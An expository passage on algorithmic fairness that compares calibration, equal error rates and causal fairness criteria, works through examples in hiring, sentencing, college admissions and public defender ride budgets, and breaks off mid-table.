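*Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2024) compares risk scores with hiring. Suppose past sexism has left men more likely than women to be qualified for a job. An employer's judgment that an applicant is qualified is then more likely to be right about a man than about a woman. To restore calibration, the employer would have to mark women down, and many people would think fairness gives no reason to do that. If fairness doesn't require calibration in hiring, it is hard to explain why it should in sentencing. Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that the two cases should be treated the same way but less sure what that way is.

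Other philosophers still defend predictive parity. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, treats equal predictive values as the only formal test of whether a procedure discriminates, and treats the justice of the procedure's results as a separate question. If the rooms counted as demographic groups, the coin method would fail this test when it is applied to yes-or-no predictions, which seems a good reason to doubt the test.

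### Rooms and social groups

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the example uses an unusual kind of probability. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin many times. A court cannot measure a defendant's risk this way, so it estimates the risk from what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that such predictions may violate a person's right to be treated as an individual. If so, fairness might require a safeguard, such as equal error rates, that the coin example does not need.

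Coins and people do differ in this way, but the reoffending version of the argument already covers predictions based on other people's data. A defendant whom the court misjudged by looking at similar people may well have a complaint, but it is hard to see how misjudging people in the other room equally often would answer it.

A more serious objection is that the room example leaves out history. People don't lose homes or jobs for being in room B, and they can escape its error rate by leaving. But people in a disadvantaged racial group may meet similar errors from the police, lenders and employers, and each error can make the next more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this objection. Grant points out that poor people often lack the traits that predict good outcomes, so a poor borrower who would certainly repay has trouble proving it. Lazar and Stone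 argue that a history of injustice gives people reasons to care about a model's performance that they might not have had if history had gone differently.

Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and affects which traits people have, but replies that one counterexample is enough. That reply works against the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but not against the narrower claim that fairness requires them between groups with a history of injustice, because the people in the rooms are not such groups. Defenders of the narrower claim still have to explain how that history makes unequal error rates wrong.

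Explanations of why unequal error rates seem unfair tend to point to what the errors do to people. Lazar and Stone object to models that are less accurate for disadvantaged groups when someone could make them more accurate for those groups without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Making more errors in the other group would equalize the rates but would not answer this objection, which calls for better predictions for the disadvantaged group. Grant and Mayson note that a high false positive rate for Black prisoners seems unfair if the label leads to more time in prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. The rate is the same in both cases, so the difference in fairness must come from the consequences.

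In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) treats unequal error rates as evidence of possible unfairness. In Hellman's view, calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. The ratio of false positives to false negatives is more relevant to how to act because it reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse. If a court would rather release several dangerous people than jail one harmless person, it should apply that preference to every race. A different ratio for Black and White defendants suggests that the court may not be doing so, that its data may be biased, or that its tool may compound an earlier injustice. But the ratio also depends on base rates, so Hellman does not claim that a difference is unfair in itself.

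This view is compatible with the coin example, where the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 3 in room A and 1 in room B for innocent reasons. A gap is stronger evidence of unfairness when such innocent explanations are less likely, which is why a gap in speech recognition is more suspicious than one in diabetes screening.

Even when fair predictions harm a disadvantaged group, Hedden would first look for a remedy other than changing the algorithm. A city whose congestion charge burdens poor drivers can keep the charge and cut those drivers' income tax, which may work better than a complicated set of exemptions. But a company that sells risk scores to courts has no such options. Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm if no better remedy is available.

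### Equal chances for people who deserve the same

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) offers a fuller moral defense of equal error rates. It starts from an example adapted from Robert Long, in which a teacher grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, giving an A to 3 Buddhists and 300 Muslims and a B to everyone else. In each group, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct, so predictive parity holds. But of the 102 Buddhists who wrote A papers, only 2 receive an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who did.

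A teacher who graded students by religion alone, without reading their papers, would produce almost the same numbers. Checking for unequal error rates would reveal this, but checking for predictive parity would not.

The principle that Loi and colleagues propose is that people who equally deserve a benefit should have equal expectations of receiving it, whatever their group. Let U be the benefit a person gets, G the person's group, and J whatever justifies getting more or less, such as need or effort. A procedure satisfies the principle if

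E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

for all groups g and g′ and every level j, where E is the average expected benefit. Imperfect procedures will always treat some equally deserving people differently. The principle permits such luck as long as it does not favor a socially salient group, meaning one that matters to how people treat each other in many parts of life. If courts acquit innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates, that may be fair. If they convict 30 percent of innocent Black men and 20 percent of innocent White men, Loi and colleagues consider it unfair, even if something other than race causes the gap. Hedden's rooms are not socially salient, so they are no counterexample to this principle.

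The principle requires equalized odds when the decision itself is the benefit and the true outcome justifies it. Loi and colleagues give the example of a city that pays cash assistance to keep children in school. They assume that the children who ought to get the money are exactly those who would otherwise leave early. Among these children, the chance of getting it should then be the same in every racial group. It should also be the same across groups among children who would stay anyway.

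We can use the numbers from the invented court to see what would be lost by enforcing half of this requirement, equal opportunity. If "new arrest" becomes "leaves school early" and the city gives 80 grants to the 80 children whose risk is 60 percent, the grants reach 36 of the 40 early leavers in group A (90 percent) and 12 of the 20 in group B (60 percent). The best way to equalize these shares with the same 80 grants is to move 15 of them from group A children with a 60 percent risk to group B children with a 10 percent risk. The share is then 67.5 percent in both groups, but the grants reach only about 40 early leavers instead of 48.

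Loi and colleagues recognize that equalized odds can favor children at lower risk in one group over children at higher risk in another. They call this counterintuitive, but reply that violating either of the main criteria is also counterintuitive. The deeper disagreement is about what makes two children equally deserving. The principle supports equalized odds if what matters is whether the children will in fact leave school. If what matters is their risk, as far as anyone can know it, a single threshold satisfies the principle because children with the same risk get the same decision. The factual reading is natural in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is wrong however guilty he looked. The risk reading seems better for diabetes screening, because the test is meant to find out what nobody yet knows.

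In other cases the same principle requires equal predictive values. Loi and colleagues mention a company that recommends a Formula 1 experience to amateur drivers it considers safe enough. The benefit or harm comes from what happens on the track, so people who get the same recommendation should face the same chances in every group. Loi and colleagues accept that fairness coincides with either statistical criterion only in "highly special" cases.

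### Parity as an end or as a means

People can support a parity rule as an end or as a means. Those who support it as an end think equal rates are worth having even if they improve nobody's life, while those who support it as a means expect it to lead to better results than the alternatives. Evidence about outcomes can persuade the second group to drop the rule, but the first group can only learn from it what people lose under the rule.

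The view that equal error rates matter for their own sake is open to the leveling down objection, an old objection to egalitarianism. The health system could equalize false negative rates partly by missing more cases of diabetes among Asian patients. Anyone who holds this view must say that the change would be better in one respect, even though it would benefit nobody.

Treating parity as a means to good results avoids this difficulty and can be quite plausible. A regulator can check a hiring rate far more easily than it can estimate what each rejection does to an applicant's life, and a clear rule gives companies less room to invent excuses. This is a form of rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules that would have the best results overall instead of calculating the results of each act. Whether a parity rule would have the best results is a factual question, and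 the answer may differ between hiring and medicine.

In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) examine the parity literature from a consequentialist point of view. They note that blinding restricts how decisions are made without checking the results. Equal error rates do use outcome data, but they cover very little of what consequentialists care about. Anyone who judges fairness by them looks only at the people being decided about and the immediate result, and assumes that one statistical relation between predictions and outcomes is all that matters. A loan can help someone start a business that supports a neighborhood, or it can lead to financial ruin, and an approval rate does not distinguish the two.

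In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) makes the related criticism that most definitions of algorithmic bias treat it as a departure from profit maximization and so reflect the decision-maker's interests. Kasy proposes studying how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

### What consequentialists have to answer

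Card and Smith are frank about the difficulties of their own approach. One way to write the value of an action is

V = Σ γᵗ E[v(sₜ₊₁)],

with the sum running over all future times t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here sₜ₊₁ is the state of the world after the next step, v says how good that state is, E takes the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Every part of the formula invites disagreement.

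Defining v requires deciding who counts. A bail decision affects the defendant, possible victims, and the families of both. A consequentialist may also count animals and people not yet born. Aggregating well-being is also a problem, because nobody has a reliable way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and a simple total doesn't show how well-being is distributed. Card and Smith conclude that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone, and that promoting one is a political act.

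The discount factor γ sets how much future benefits count. If γ is 0, only the immediate result counts, as in a parity test, while at 1 a benefit in a thousand years counts as much as one today. With γ at 0.97 per year, a benefit 50 years away counts for about 22 percent of its full value. Economists discount routinely, but Card and Smith see no obvious moral reason why a person should matter less for being born later. In practice, uncertainty forces some discounting because predictions get worse further ahead. People also do not know how bad their own predictions are, and it seems wrong to excuse someone who did harm merely because they had a poor model of the world.

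Outcomes are harder to compare in some cases than in others. In diabetes screening, a rough estimate of a test's harms and benefits to the patient helps a lot. Bail sets one person's liberty against another's safety, and no estimate can settle how a court should compare them. Parity rules do not avoid this problem. A legislature that equalizes false negative rates instead of false positive rates has also decided whose misclassification matters more, but without discussing the decision as a choice about outcomes.

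### Beyond the total

Consequentialists can give weight to how outcomes are distributed, although critics often assume they must maximize a total. Suppose a health service is choosing among four policies for two groups of equal size. The table shows the extra healthy days per person each year under each policy.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total | Sum of square roots | Worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
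| P | 1 | 25 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Q | 9 | 16 | 25 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| R | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.3 | 10 | 0 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

P is best under a rule that maximizes the total. Q is best under a rule that maximizes the sum of square roots, which gives priority to the worse off because an extra day raises the square root of 1 far more than the square root of 25. R is best under a maximin rule, which is based only on the outcome for the worse-off group. A rule based only on the gap ranks R and S equally, although everyone is better off under R.

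*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) places such rules in one family. For exponents α above 0, the rule raises each person's benefit to the power α and adds up the results. When α is 1, the sum is the total benefit, and as α falls from 1 towards 0, the rule gives more priority to the worse off. The family extends to negative exponents if the sign of the sum is reversed, and it approaches maximin as α goes to minus infinity.

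Maximin can be extreme. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. By maximin, the first model is better because the second would leave one person 0.02 worse off, even though the other four would gain much more. Heidari and colleagues prefer the second, and most people would probably agree.

Another view, sufficientarianism, holds that what matters is whether people have enough. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, repeat Harry Frankfurt's example of ten people who each need five units of medicine to survive when only 40 units exist. Everyone would die if the medicine were shared equally, but eight people could be saved if they received five units each.

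Hertweck and colleagues still see a use for comparing groups. No real system achieves the ideal distribution, whatever the ideal is, and comparing groups can show whether the failures fall mainly on one of them. If the medicine ought to save eight people and the two who go without always come from the same minority, counting survivors would miss the problem. A consequentialist can include this concern by assigning such patterns a negative value, which would add another column to the table.

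### Behind a veil of ignorance

One way to choose among these rules is to imagine not knowing which person one will be. John Rawls called this a veil of ignorance and used it to argue for principles that protect the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar idea to defend maximizing average well-being. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, describe both with one formula. A person who has probability pᵢ of becoming person i, with well-being uᵢ, chooses the policy with the highest value of

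Σ pᵢφ(uᵢ).

If φ is a straight line, the person maximizes the average, as Harsanyi proposed. If φ flattens as well-being rises, like the square root, the person is cautious about ending up badly off and will give up some of the average to avoid it. Extreme caution leads to maximin. On this account, a preference for fairness is a form of caution about who one will turn out to be. The formula also works for groups, with each group's average well-being in place of uᵢ.

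Liang and Lu ask whether anyone behind the veil would choose a parity rule, and give a medical example in which no one would. Suppose patients are split evenly between two groups, and doctors know only which group a patient is in. In one group 80 percent need treatment, and in the other 20 percent do. If the doctors treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second, they make the right decision for 80 percent of each group. This violates equalized odds, which in this case requires treating both groups at the same rate. If they treat half of each group, they are right for only 50 percent of each. If they treat everyone, they are right for 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. Compared with the first policy, any equal rate leaves at least one group worse off and neither better off, so nobody behind the veil would choose it, however cautious they were.

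They also prove a more general result about rules that maximize accuracy under demographic parity, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or equalized odds. For any such rule and any rule based on the formula above, there is some population in which the two lead to different policies, provided that patients differ in which decision is best for them. The two can agree in particular cases. If 80 percent of both groups needed treatment, for example, treating everyone could satisfy both rules.

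The proof assumes that well-being depends only on a person's need and the decision. But someone behind the veil might also choose parity if they expected unequal error rates to cause distrust or confirm a stereotype. The veil can therefore justify parity as a means to well-being in some populations, but not as a rule for every population. Liang and Lu conclude that parity rules need a different justification, not that they are mistaken. The principle of Loi and colleagues is one candidate, because it is based on what equally deserving people can expect and not on which policy a person ignorant of their identity would prefer.

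### What people consider fair

Hedden and his critics both rely on intuitions about what is fair. To test whether people see unequal performance as unfair, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 percent accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78 percent accurate. Respondents rated the fairness of three final systems on a seven-point scale. One was 88 percent accurate for both races, another was 83 percent accurate for both, and the third was 88 percent accurate for Race A and 78 percent for Race B.

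When the separate models performed equally well, respondents rated systems with equal accuracy higher. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference had the highest average rating. Its lead over the system that gave both races the average accuracy was statistically significant, but its lead over the one that raised both to the higher level was much weaker and met only a loose standard of significance in three of four comparisons.

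Respondents' views also seemed to depend on the reason for the gap. If the race with better results had more training data, they showed no clear preference among the three systems. If that race had less data, they were more inclined to accept the gap, presumably because they thought cancer was harder to detect in the other race.

These answers fit the view that unequal performance need not be unfair, but they are a weak test of it. Tong and colleagues did not tell respondents the base rates. Instead, they showed the accuracy of separate models as a simpler sign that the groups differed. They also did not ask about false positives or false negatives. Most respondents were young and familiar with machine learning. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 85 remained after many dropped out and others failed checks on their answers.

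The ratings are also awkward for consequentialists. Raising accuracy to 88 percent for both races would help patients of Race B and harm no one, yet respondents rated it no fairer than leaving those patients at 78 percent. Perhaps they doubted the improvement was possible. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judged each system by how far it departed from the original figures.

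## College admissions: rules that lower both diversity and preparedness

Judging a policy by its outcomes is easier when people agree on which outcomes are good, as they largely do in diabetes screening. Members of a college admissions committee may disagree about how to fill its limited places. One may want the best-prepared class, while another would accept slightly lower scores for a more diverse one.

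In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when a college adopts a formal fairness criterion for admissions. They found that several popular criteria produce a class that is both less prepared and less diverse than another class the college could have admitted. Corbett-Davies and colleagues extended the work in 2023.

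### A college with two goals

Suppose a college has 155 places and 400 applicants. Half of the applicants belong to a target group that the college wants to represent better. The college measures each applicant's preparedness by their chance of graduating if admitted, which it estimates from their test score and group. For simplicity, this chance is always either 80 or 40 percent.

| Chance of graduating | Target group | Other applicants |
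|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 50 | 100 |
| 40 percent | 150 | 100 |

Everyone who gets a place accepts it. The committee cares about both the expected number of graduates in the class and the number of students from the target group.

To get as many graduates as possible, the college admits all 150 applicants with an 80 percent chance of graduating. If it fills the last five places from the target group, it admits 55 target students and expects 122 graduates. To include more target students, it has to replace stronger applicants from outside the group with weaker target applicants, and each replacement lowers the expected number of graduates by 0.4. With 80 target students it expects 112 graduates, and with 155 it expects 82.

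These policies make up the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible policies for which doing better on one goal means doing worse on the other. A policy is feasible if it admits no more people than the college has places for. Any feasible policy off the frontier is Pareto dominated, meaning another feasible policy does at least as well on both goals and better on one.

The formal definition uses people's preferences. Let m(x) be the chance of graduating for an applicant with characteristics x. A committee member values admitting that applicant at

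u(x) = m(x) + λ · 1[target group],

where the last term is λ for target applicants and 0 for everyone else. The number λ is 0 or more and gives the value of one extra target student, measured in graduates. Members with different values of λ form a family of utility functions. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is one feasible alternative that every member of the family strictly prefers. The committee can then reject the policy without resolving its disagreement about diversity.

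### Five causal criteria

Nilforoshan and colleagues studied causal versions of equal error rates and of blinding. These use two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0). Y(1) is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and Y(0) is whether the applicant would graduate if rejected. D is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, A is the applicant's group, and X is everything the college knows about the applicant. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

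*Counterfactual predictive parity* concerns the people the college turns down:

Y(1) ⊥ A | D = 0.

Among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted must be the same in each group.

*Counterfactual equalized odds* adapts a criterion from the COMPAS debate:

D ⊥ A | Y(1).

The college must admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the same share of each group among those who would not.

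*Conditional principal fairness* takes both potential outcomes into account:

D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1), W.

W is some part of what the college knows about an applicant, such as home region. Among applicants from one region who would graduate only if this college admits them, the college must admit the same share of each group. The same requirement applies to every other combination of region and potential outcomes.

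The other two criteria limit the effect of race on decisions. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X],

where D(a′) is the decision an applicant would get if their race were a′. Among applicants with the same race and test score, the college must admit the same share as it would if their race had been different. This is much stricter than blinding. A person of another race might have gone to a different school and earned a different score, and the criterion covers those indirect effects too.

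*Path-specific fairness* covers only some of the ways in which race affects a decision:

E[D_Π(a′) | W] = E[D | W].

Π is a set of causal paths that the college considers illegitimate, and D_Π(a′) is what the decision would be if race changed to a′ along those paths alone. In the researchers' model, race affects schooling, schooling affects preparation for college, and both schooling and preparation affect the test score. A college might accept the influence of race through preparation but object when better schooling raises scores without improving preparation, for example through test coaching.

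The model's equations make this concrete. If S is schooling and M is preparation, the test score is

T = 50 + 4S + 4M + SM + noise.

Schooling averages 0 in the target group and 1 outside it, and preparation equals schooling plus a random amount. With no noise, a target applicant whose schooling and preparation are both 0 scores 50. If her race had been different, both would have been 1, and she would have scored 59. If the change in race had acted only along the illegitimate path, her schooling would have been 1 but her preparation would have stayed at 0, and she would have scored 54. Path-specific fairness compares how the college treats applicants like her at their actual scores with how it would treat them at the scores they would get through the illegitimate path alone.

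### More conditions than thresholds

In the invented college, the best policy under counterfactual equalized odds admits half of the people in each group who would graduate and a quarter of those who would not.

| Expected number admitted | Target group | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent chance of graduating | 50 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| 40 percent chance of graduating | 25 of 150 | 10 of 100 |
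| Would graduate if admitted | 50 of 100 | 60 of 120 |
| Would not graduate if admitted | 25 of 100 | 20 of 80 |

The class has 75 target students and 110 expected graduates. Outside the target group, the college has turned down 30 applicants with an 80 percent chance of graduating and admitted 10 with a 40 percent chance. Nobody on the committee wants that result, whatever they think about diversity. The policy with 80 target students and 112 expected graduates is better on both goals, so it strongly dominates this one.

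Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that this result is typical. Their theorem assumes that committee members agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and rank the applicants within each group in the same order, though they may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups. It also assumes that the values u(x) are spread continuously instead of bunching at a few numbers, and that each group can contain applicants worth admitting. Under these assumptions, for almost every joint distribution of characteristics and potential outcomes, every feasible policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated.

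The same holds for conditional principal fairness if W has finitely many possible values, all of them possible in every group. It also holds for path-specific fairness under similar conditions, for almost every distribution of the characteristics applicants would have had as members of another group.

The proof first shows that every policy on the frontier sets an admission threshold for each group. If a policy admitted a weaker applicant and rejected a stronger one from the same group, every committee member would prefer to swap them. A policy on the frontier also fills all the college's places, as long as enough applicants are worth admitting. With two groups, the college has two thresholds to set, and both are fixed once it fills its places and admits an equal share of each group's future graduates. The shares admitted among applicants who would not graduate can then be equal only by coincidence.

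The invented college has bunched values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but the reasoning is the same. The coincidence would occur if the college had about 128 places instead of 155.

The theorem holds for "almost every" distribution, meaning that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible distributions, just as a line takes up no area on a page. If there are k possible combinations of characteristics and outcomes, a distribution is a list of k shares that add up to 1, or a point in a space with k − 1 dimensions. When scores can take infinitely many values, the space has infinitely many dimensions and no standard measure of volume, so the researchers use a generalization called prevalence.

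Two groups with identical distributions are one exception, because a single threshold would treat them equally by every measure. Real groups are unlikely to be identical but may be similar, and the theorem does not show how much worse a dominated policy is. In the invented college, the loss is modest. With 75 target students, the college could expect 114 graduates instead of 110.

The theorem also does not apply to every parity rule. Demographic parity adds only one condition, so two thresholds are enough to satisfy it and fill the places. In the invented college, this rule admits 77 or 78 students from each group and produces about 113 graduates, an outcome on the frontier. A committee may still have no good reason to choose that point over its neighbors, but choosing it does not lower both diversity and preparedness.

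Counterfactual predictive parity also adds just one condition. The invented college satisfies it by maximizing graduates, because everyone it then rejects has the same 40 percent chance of graduating. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved a less favorable result for a more realistic case, in which the chances of graduating in each group follow beta distributions (a standard family of curves between 0 and 1) with different averages but the same concentration parameter. If the target group has the lower average, which is often why a college seeks more diversity, every policy that satisfies counterfactual predictive parity is strongly dominated.

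### Why one criterion leads to a lottery

If W includes everything the college knows, path-specific fairness can force it to admit all applicants with the same probability. Suppose the applicants most likely to be admitted are target applicants with a score of 70, and their probability of admission is p. If their race had been different along the chosen path, they would have had a range of other scores. Path-specific fairness requires the average probability of admission at those scores, for members of the other group, to be p as well. Since none of these probabilities can exceed p, they must all equal p.

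If people with a score of 70 could have ended up with any score at all, everyone in the other group must have probability p. Target applicants with any other score must also have a probability equal to an average over the other group, so theirs is p too. The college therefore has to run a lottery in which every applicant has the same chance. The argument also covers counterfactual fairness, the case where Π contains every path from race to the decision.

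The result depends on the assumption that a change of race could lead to any score. In the model, changing a target applicant's race along the path from schooling to the test adds 4 + M points. Applicants with the same score can differ in preparation, so they would gain different amounts. Without the SM term, all target applicants would gain 4 points, and the college could satisfy the criterion by setting the cutoff 4 points higher for applicants outside the target group.

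Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, and they are probably right. Still, a seemingly small choice in the model determines whether the college may use test scores at all. Oddly, if the college also knows applicants' ages, and race does not affect age, it may select by age but must still ignore scores.

### A million simulated applicants

Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated one million applicants competing for 250,000 places, with a third of them in the target group. The model's equations give an average test score of 51 in the target group and 60 outside it. The average chance of graduating if admitted is 50 percent in the target group and 67.5 percent outside it. Applicants can still graduate elsewhere if rejected, with average chances of 41 percent in the target group and 59 percent outside it.

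For each of the five criteria, the researchers worked out every combination of diversity and preparedness that a policy satisfying it could achieve. None of these sets reaches the frontier. For counterfactual and path-specific fairness, the set is a line segment, because those criteria allow only lotteries.

A lottery for all the places would admit about 83,000 target students and produce about 154,000 graduates. By a rough calculation from the same equations, a college that admitted the top-scoring quarter of each group would have just as many target students and roughly 210,000 graduates. It could then give up some of those additional graduates for a more diverse class and still do better than the lottery on both goals.

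The 2022 simulation had 100,000 applicants and places for half of them, and it treated admitting a target student as worth a quarter as much as producing a graduate. The best policy under each criterion was again strongly dominated. Neither simulation uses data from a real college, so they illustrate the theorem but do not show how large the losses would be in practice.

### Who might still prefer a dominated policy

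The theorem covers everyone who values both graduates and diversity, or values one and is neutral about the other. Corbett-Davies and colleagues extended it to people who value each additional target student less as the number of such students grows. But a policy that is dominated for all these people may still appeal to someone with other preferences.

Committee members might disagree about how to rank applicants within a group. In the simulation's model, admission raises the chance of graduating from 38 to 50 percent for an applicant with preparation 0, but only from 92 to 95 percent for one with preparation 3. A member who wants as many people as possible to get a degree somewhere would admit the applicant with preparation 0, because admission has a larger treatment effect on that applicant. A member who wants the best-prepared class would admit the applicant with preparation 3. If both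 sit on the committee, a policy without thresholds might be on the frontier. This does not justify the fairness criteria, though, because the theorem would apply again if all members ranked applicants by treatment effect.

People who value parity as an end are also outside the family, so they can use the theorem only to see what the target group may lose under their view.

A rule might instead require only roughly equal rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues believe their criticism still broadly applies, but the argument changes because some frontier policies may satisfy such a rule. Suppose the rule allows the invented college gaps in admission rates of up to five percentage points between groups, both among people who would graduate and among people who would not. Only the frontier policies with 74 or 75 target students pass. The rule then no longer lowers both diversity and preparedness,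 but it leaves the committee almost no choice, and it sets the number of target students for reasons unrelated to how much anyone values diversity.

*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) uses the same admissions example to propose a more permissive test, which compares a policy's fairness statistics with those of a counterfactual baseline world. A range of frontier policies satisfies this test perfectly. It could rule out some bad policies, but the committee would still have to state its preferences to choose among the rest.

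### Fairness as one of the goals

A college could treat fairness as a goal to trade off against others instead of imposing it as a constraint. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) studies the frontier between a decision-maker's utility and a fairness score. The score is based on the average benefit each group receives from the decisions, and could be, for instance, the gap between the groups or the benefit to the worse-off group.

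They proved that if the decision-maker may treat groups differently, every policy on this frontier uses a fixed threshold for each group, applied to its members' chances of success, with no lotteries. This extends earlier results, which covered only complete equality on particular measures, to partial equality. It is consistent with the admissions theorem because each fairness score uses one average per group, which a threshold can adjust, whereas counterfactual equalized odds requires two equalities at once. A policy that closes the gap completely can be on this frontier because a smaller gap now counts as a benefit in itself.

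However, some of these thresholds are maximums, so depending on the fairness score, the best policy may accept people with a low chance of success and refuse those with a high one, as the bank did under predictive parity. Wilms and Heitz found that this can also happen with scores that measure how decisions affect people. Measuring consequences therefore does not prevent perverse choices if the aim is to equalize two groups' averages.

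Their result could be useful in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether a company could have achieved its goal with less inequality. The frontier gives the best result any algorithm could achieve. An analyst can locate it using only the distribution of success probabilities in each group, which is easier to estimate accurately than each person's probability of success.

### What it means to change someone's race

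Unlike the other three criteria, counterfactual and path-specific fairness require the college to know what would have happened if an applicant's race had been different, and it is unclear what that means. Some statisticians hold that only things people could in principle manipulate can be causes. Even those who reject that view have to specify what else changes along with race, including whether the applicant's parents or neighborhood would be different.

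Researchers often avoid the difficulty by studying perceived race. For example, they can change the name on a job application and see whether employers respond differently. This works for the direct effect of race on a decision-maker, but it does not help much with the effect of race on schooling, which builds up over a childhood and is what separates these criteria from simple blinding.

### When the law forbids using race

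US courts are generally suspicious of decisions that explicitly use race. Affirmative action in college admissions was the main exception until 2023, when the Supreme Court, in *SFFA v. Harvard*, barred colleges from explicitly considering race. Colleges may still consider "an applicant's discussion of how race affected the applicant's life", and they may seek economic or geographic diversity. They can still use separate thresholds for applicants from poor families, but most policies on the frontier described above are now illegal if the target group is a racial group.

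The fairness criteria do not offer a way around the ruling. To satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, the hypothetical college explicitly used group membership, admitting 17 percent of the weaker applicants in the target group and 10 percent of those outside it. If the college must treat applicants alike when they have the same chance of graduating, it can satisfy this criterion only with a lottery that gives every applicant the same odds of admission.

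The ban also increases the number of graduates a college must give up to become more diverse. In the invented college, 60 percent of the weaker applicants belong to the target group, compared with a third of the stronger ones. A college that cannot consider group membership can therefore increase diversity only by giving places to weaker applicants regardless of group. If it admitted 75 target students on average, its expected number of graduates would fall to 89, compared with 114 if it could use separate thresholds.

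Whether a policy is dominated depends on which alternatives are available. If the college may consider group membership, the equal lottery is clearly dominated, because it gives 77 or 78 target students on average and about 85 graduates when the college could have 80 target students and 112 graduates. But no race-blind policy in this college beats the lottery on both goals, partly because the example has only two levels of preparation. With more levels, a race-blind college could usually do better than a lottery. Because the law may permit only rules that all groups share, *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) computes one frontier for those rules and another for rules specific to each group.

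The line between these two kinds of rule is not always clear. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a trained algorithm that had no access to the protected trait but still applied different thresholds to different groups. This can happen when other features correlate closely enough with the trait. Race-blind policies are usually lawful in the United States if they also avoid obvious proxies for race, but an algorithm can combine many features that are not obvious proxies on their own.

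## Rides to court: stating preferences and computing the best policy

An admissions committee whose members disagree about diversity has to settle on some preference before it can pick a policy from the frontier. For such problems, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, propose asking people which trade-offs they would accept, writing the answers as a utility function, and computing the policy that scores highest on it. Their example is a public defender's office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer and has a limited budget for driving clients to court.

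Missing a court date in the United States can lead to jail. The judge often issues a bench warrant, which orders the police to arrest the person. Officers rarely search for people with these warrants, but they usually arrest them at the next encounter, such as a traffic stop. In Santa Clara County, California, 10 to 15 percent of public defender clients' court dates end in a bench warrant, according to *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025).

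### The most appearances per dollar

Suppose first that the office only wants as many clients as possible to appear. It estimates each client's chance of appearing without a ride, Y(0), and with one, Y(1), and divides the difference by the price of the ride, c:

ρ = [Y(1) − Y(0)] / c.

It then gives rides to the clients with the highest ρ until the money runs out. If rides cost $5 per mile in each direction, a client who lives two miles from court needs a $20 ride. If that client has an 80 percent chance of appearing without a ride and would certainly appear with one, the office pays $100 per additional appearance. A client who lives six miles away and has a 60 percent chance of appearing without a ride needs a $60 ride, or $150 per additional appearance. The first client gets the ride, although the second is twice as likely to miss court without one.

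Chohlas-Wood and colleagues applied this rule to records of 65,193 court dates in Santa Clara County from 2017 to 2023. They used the records up to 2020 to model who appears without help, based on age, race or ethnicity, seriousness of the charge, past appearances, hearing date and distance to court. They assumed everyone who gets a ride appears. With a budget of $50,000 a year, the office would spend an average of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse.

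An invented example shows what can be lost by closing such a gap. An office has $1,600 to spend on rides for 200 clients. The 100 in group A live near the court and need a $20 ride, while the 100 in group B live farther away and need a $40 ride. Without a ride, 60 clients in group A have a 40 percent chance of missing court, the other 40 have a 30 percent chance, and everyone in group B has a 50 percent chance. Everyone who gets a ride appears.

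In group A, $100 pays for five rides, which add 2 appearances among the higher-risk clients or 1.5 among the lower-risk ones. In group B, $100 pays for two and a half rides, which add 1.25 appearances. To get the most appearances, the office must spend everything on group A, although everyone in group B is more likely to miss court. The table compares this policy with two others on the Pareto frontier.

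| | Most appearances | Intermediate | Equal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides for group A | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Rides for group B | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Spending per client, A and B | $16 and $0 | $12 and $4 | $8 and $8 |
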